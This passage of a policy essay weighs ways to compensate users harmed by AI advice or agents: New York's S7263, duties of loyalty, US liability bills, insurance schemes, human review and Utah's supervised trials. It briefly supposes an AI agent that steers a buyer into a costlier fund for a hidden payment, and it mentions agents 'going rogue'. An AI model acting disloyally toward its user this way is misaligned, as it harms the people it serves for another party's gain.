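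New York's proposal restricted impersonation and also "substantive" advice that a person would need a licence to give. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unlicensed practice began. The objection is fair, since American courts have argued over that line for decades, even for human advisers.

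The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, removing the private right to sue. Under the current text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The attorney general may also ask for "such other remedies" as the court thinks appropriate, which might include refunds or compensation, but the bill does not promise users either. A company could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, but it would have a defence if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

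The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* records no floor vote. The Assembly version, which also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, reached its third reading on 1 June. It doesn't require proof that the company "knowingly" permitted the impersonation. Both bills will lapse at the end of December unless the legislature passes them.

Neither version of the bill would help the two men, because the covered professions include medicine, nursing, engineering, architecture and law, but not insurance, investment advice, mortgages or real estate. Adding insurance agents to the current bill would not help the homeowner, because his assistant never claimed to be an insurance agent. If the original version had covered them, he might have been able to claim the full $198,200 by arguing that New York requires a licence to recommend insurance for a fee.

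### Duties of loyalty for AI agents

Legal scholars have looked to agency law, which requires human agents to follow instructions and put the client's interests first. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to describe what can go wrong when an AI agent knows more than its user and has wide discretion. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and well-designed incentives, will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue that computer scientists have focused on getting AI agents to do what users want but have neglected loyalty and disclosure, including in AI agents that shop.

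A duty of loyalty covers a kind of harm that product liability would probably miss. Suppose a fund company pays the AI agent's provider for sending it orders, and the AI agent picks that company's fund, which charges 0.75% a year, instead of an equivalent one that charges 0.05%. On $50,000, the buyer pays an extra $350 a year. Nothing malfunctioned, but a loyal agent would have chosen the cheaper fund. Courts can also make a disloyal fiduciary hand over the secret payments it received, even if the client cannot prove a loss.

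The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues for placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, instead of asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, partly because AI agents may think and act very differently from people. Such duties could help developers decide what to train AI agents to refuse. But an AI agent has no money, so an injured buyer needs a duty that binds the company behind it.

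If the provider owed such a duty, the man who wanted the broad fund would have a strong claim, because he could show that the order did not match his instruction. The homeowner would have to show that the assistant's advice was careless, since an honest mistake is not disloyal. Both would also need a right to sue for their losses, which the Investment Advisers Act does not give an adviser's clients.

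### Making developers liable

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, though experts told reporters that US law may not cover AI agents that go rogue. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Members of both parties in Congress also want to make developers liable, but most of their proposals address harm to third parties.

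One example is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would also introduce civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The two men are users rather than third parties, so a seller whose website an AI agent had damaged would have a better claim than they would.

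Other drafts have similar limits. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI system to sue its developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill on liability for hacking incidents, described in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a strict liability law for states under which victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but it applies only to catastrophic harm.

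The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would do more for buyers. It would let people sue developers over defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Its definition of harm appears to include financial injury, which would remove the main obstacle to product liability claims over bad advice. It would also ban terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a guide by the law firm Leake & Andersson. That ban would probably end the $100 liability caps in the large providers' terms.

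The homeowner would still have to prove a defect. He could argue that a sensibly designed assistant would have asked for the floor area before estimating the rebuilding cost. The provider could reply that no design gets every estimate right. The investor might find a defect easier to prove, because checking that an order matches the fund a customer named is a simple safeguard.

A business that deploys someone else's model could usually leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. If not, the business might have to pay in the developer's place, so a buyer misled by a small firm's chatbot would have two possible sources of money. The act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Congress has not passed the act, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current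 Congress ends in early January.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That might establish that the provider owed the homeowner a duty, but he would still have to prove the provider was careless. A Future of Life Institute model bill treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model and inadequate testing as evidence of a defect. Because the bill builds on existing tort law, a state would also have to make clear that it covers purely financial losses.

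### Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund

The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in 2017, and a fund to pay for damage when no insurance applied. In 2020 it proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission adopted neither proposal.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the manufacturer failed. Under a similar law for AI assistants, the homeowner would not have to argue about which company's model had produced the figure.

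Even then, somebody must define an insured error. That is harder for investments than for car crashes, because a fund that falls in value may still have been a good choice. A compensation scheme could pay for losses when the AI agent disobeyed a clear instruction, using the agent's log as proof. It would also need a deadline for reporting mistakes, because otherwise a customer whose agent bought the wrong fund could wait, keep any gain and claim only if the price fell.

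Compulsory insurance could also keep small providers out. Morris Kleiner and Richard Todd's *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter* (2007) found that states with tougher bond or net worth requirements had fewer mortgage brokers, higher foreclosure rates and more high-interest loans. The study did not establish that the requirements caused the worse loans, but it is still a reason for caution. However, the insurance mandates in Oregon and Oklahoma had no material effect on the number of investment advisers.

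### Human approval and supervised trials

Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, developers that publish their models' instructions, evaluation results and known failures would gain protection from lawsuits when professionals use their tools, VentureBeat reported. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable to their patients and clients. The protection would not apply when people use a model without a professional.

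A broader rule could require a licensed human to approve AI recommendations on large purchases. Illinois already requires licensed therapists to approve AI-generated treatment plans. If a review takes 15 minutes and the professional charges $200 an hour, the $50 fee is 0.1% of a $50,000 investment but 10% of a $500 one. The reviewer would probably notice that the AI agent had chosen a technology fund, but would need to take a fresh look at the house to notice the $300,000 mistake.

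If reviewers had only a minute for each case, they would approve nearly everything and be blamed for the errors they missed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Buyers would have someone insured to sue, but the reviews would prevent few errors.

Utah prefers to test AI under supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that reduce a company's fines, give it time to fix problems and specify when it must compensate users. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system.

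A similar trial for home insurance would catch common errors. If an assistant set cover too low for 15% of houses, reviewers of the first 250 recommendations should see nearly 40 mistakes. They would probably miss an error that affects one house in 1,000, since the chance that it appears in none of the 250 cases is about 78%. The agreement would still need to specify who pays for later mistakes. Utah also could not run a trial of AI investment advice by itself, because it cannot waive federal securities law.

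| Proposal | Who would pay | What the buyer would have to prove | The $198,200 home insurance loss | The $10,000 fund loss | Main cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for providers | The provider | Careless advice or a broken duty | Probably recoverable | Probably recoverable | Fewer assistants that discuss money |
| S7263 as amended | The company that operates the chatbot, to the state | Nothing, because the buyer cannot sue | No | No | Little |
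| Duty of loyalty and care | The provider | Disloyalty, carelessness or disobedience | If the advice was careless | Yes | Higher prices or fewer features |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | Unintended harm to a third party | No | No | Little for these purchases |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, sometimes the deployer | A defect that caused the loss | Possibly | Probably | Higher prices or more refusals |
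| No-fault compensation fund | All providers, through a levy | An error that the fund covers | Yes, if covered | Yes, if covered | The levy |
| Approval by a licensed human | The professional or their firm | Careless approval | Probably recoverable | The reviewer would probably prevent it | A fee for each purchase |
| Supervised trial | Whoever the agreement names | Whatever the agreement requires | Depends on the agreement | Depends on federal regulators | Access only through approved trials |

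### The case against more liability

Without AI assistants, most people would get no advice. In Britain, only 9% of consumers use traditional advice, only 30% hold life or income protection insurance, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, according to Mills. If that money earned two percentage points more, savers would gain £6 billion a year. An assistant that persuaded a fraction of them to move it, or persuaded parents to insure their lives, would do a lot of good.

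Liability law can make an AI provider pay for bad advice, but it does not reward good advice. Suppose 100 homeowners ask an assistant how much insurance to buy. It persuades 20 who are seriously underinsured to buy enough, and misleads two others into buying far too little. The provider could owe those two hundreds of thousands of dollars and would earn nothing extra from the 20. The safest response for the provider would be to tell all 100 to consult a professional, which most would not do.

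Licensing also protects existing sellers. The Obama White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed studies in which licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, and found little evidence that it improved quality. Insurance agents and estate agents could support strict rules for AI in the name of buyers while protecting their own commissions. Expensive licences would also suit the largest AI providers, which could afford them more easily than start-ups could.

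Human sellers are not always a good standard either. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that paid them high commissions, even when a cheaper product was plainly better. When a new rule made agents disclose the commission on one product, they recommended other products with high commissions that they didn't have to disclose. An AI assistant that takes no commission could give better advice than these agents and still carry more legal risk.

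Liability may also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that, for the dangers of the most advanced models, liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because society relies on the developers to discover the risks. The same worry applies to insurance advice, where a provider that found a 2% error rate would have created evidence a homeowner's lawyer could use against it.

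### Replies to it

Free advice can cost a buyer more than no advice when it changes a large purchase. Insurers' websites often suggest a rebuilding cost, and the homeowner might have accepted his insurer's suggestion of $500,000 if he had not consulted the assistant. More than a third of the American customers who researched cover with AI told JD Power that they had changed their policy because of it.

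A provider can also spread the loss much more easily than one homeowner can. Suppose 100,000 homeowners use an assistant and 2% of them have $200,000 too little cover as a result. If one house in 1,000 burns down each year, two of the underinsured houses will, and compensation will cost $400,000, or $4 a homeowner. The provider must also prepare for a wildfire that destroys 100 of those houses at once, at a cost of $20 million. If it needs an 8% return on the extra money it holds for this, the total comes to about $20 a homeowner a year, before legal costs. Many people would pay $20 to avoid a small chance of losing $200,000. But providers of free assistants would have to fund the protection some other way, and might reasonably offer it only to subscribers.

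The FCA's survey showed that many buyers wrongly believe they already have such protection. People who think they can get compensation have less reason to check an answer, so they are not making an informed choice to save money under the present arrangement.

The competition argument is strong against licences but weaker against a duty of care. Under a duty of care alone, anyone could start an AI service without passing an exam or getting a state's permission, and would owe compensation only for careless advice. Exempting AI providers from that duty would give them a cost advantage over human agents who owe it. The Indian study also supports a duty of loyalty for all advisers, human or AI, particularly as AI providers start to earn money from referrals.

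A stronger objection is that providers will stop answering, and the risk grows as the rule gets stricter. Strict liability for every wrong answer would probably make many of them refuse. If they were liable only for tailored recommendations that fell short of what a competent professional would have said, they could still freely explain what a deductible is or why floods need separate cover. Britain's "targeted support" is a useful precedent because it stops short of full advice but customers keep their access to the ombudsman. It covers pensions and investments, so it would not help a British homeowner who asked how much insurance to buy.
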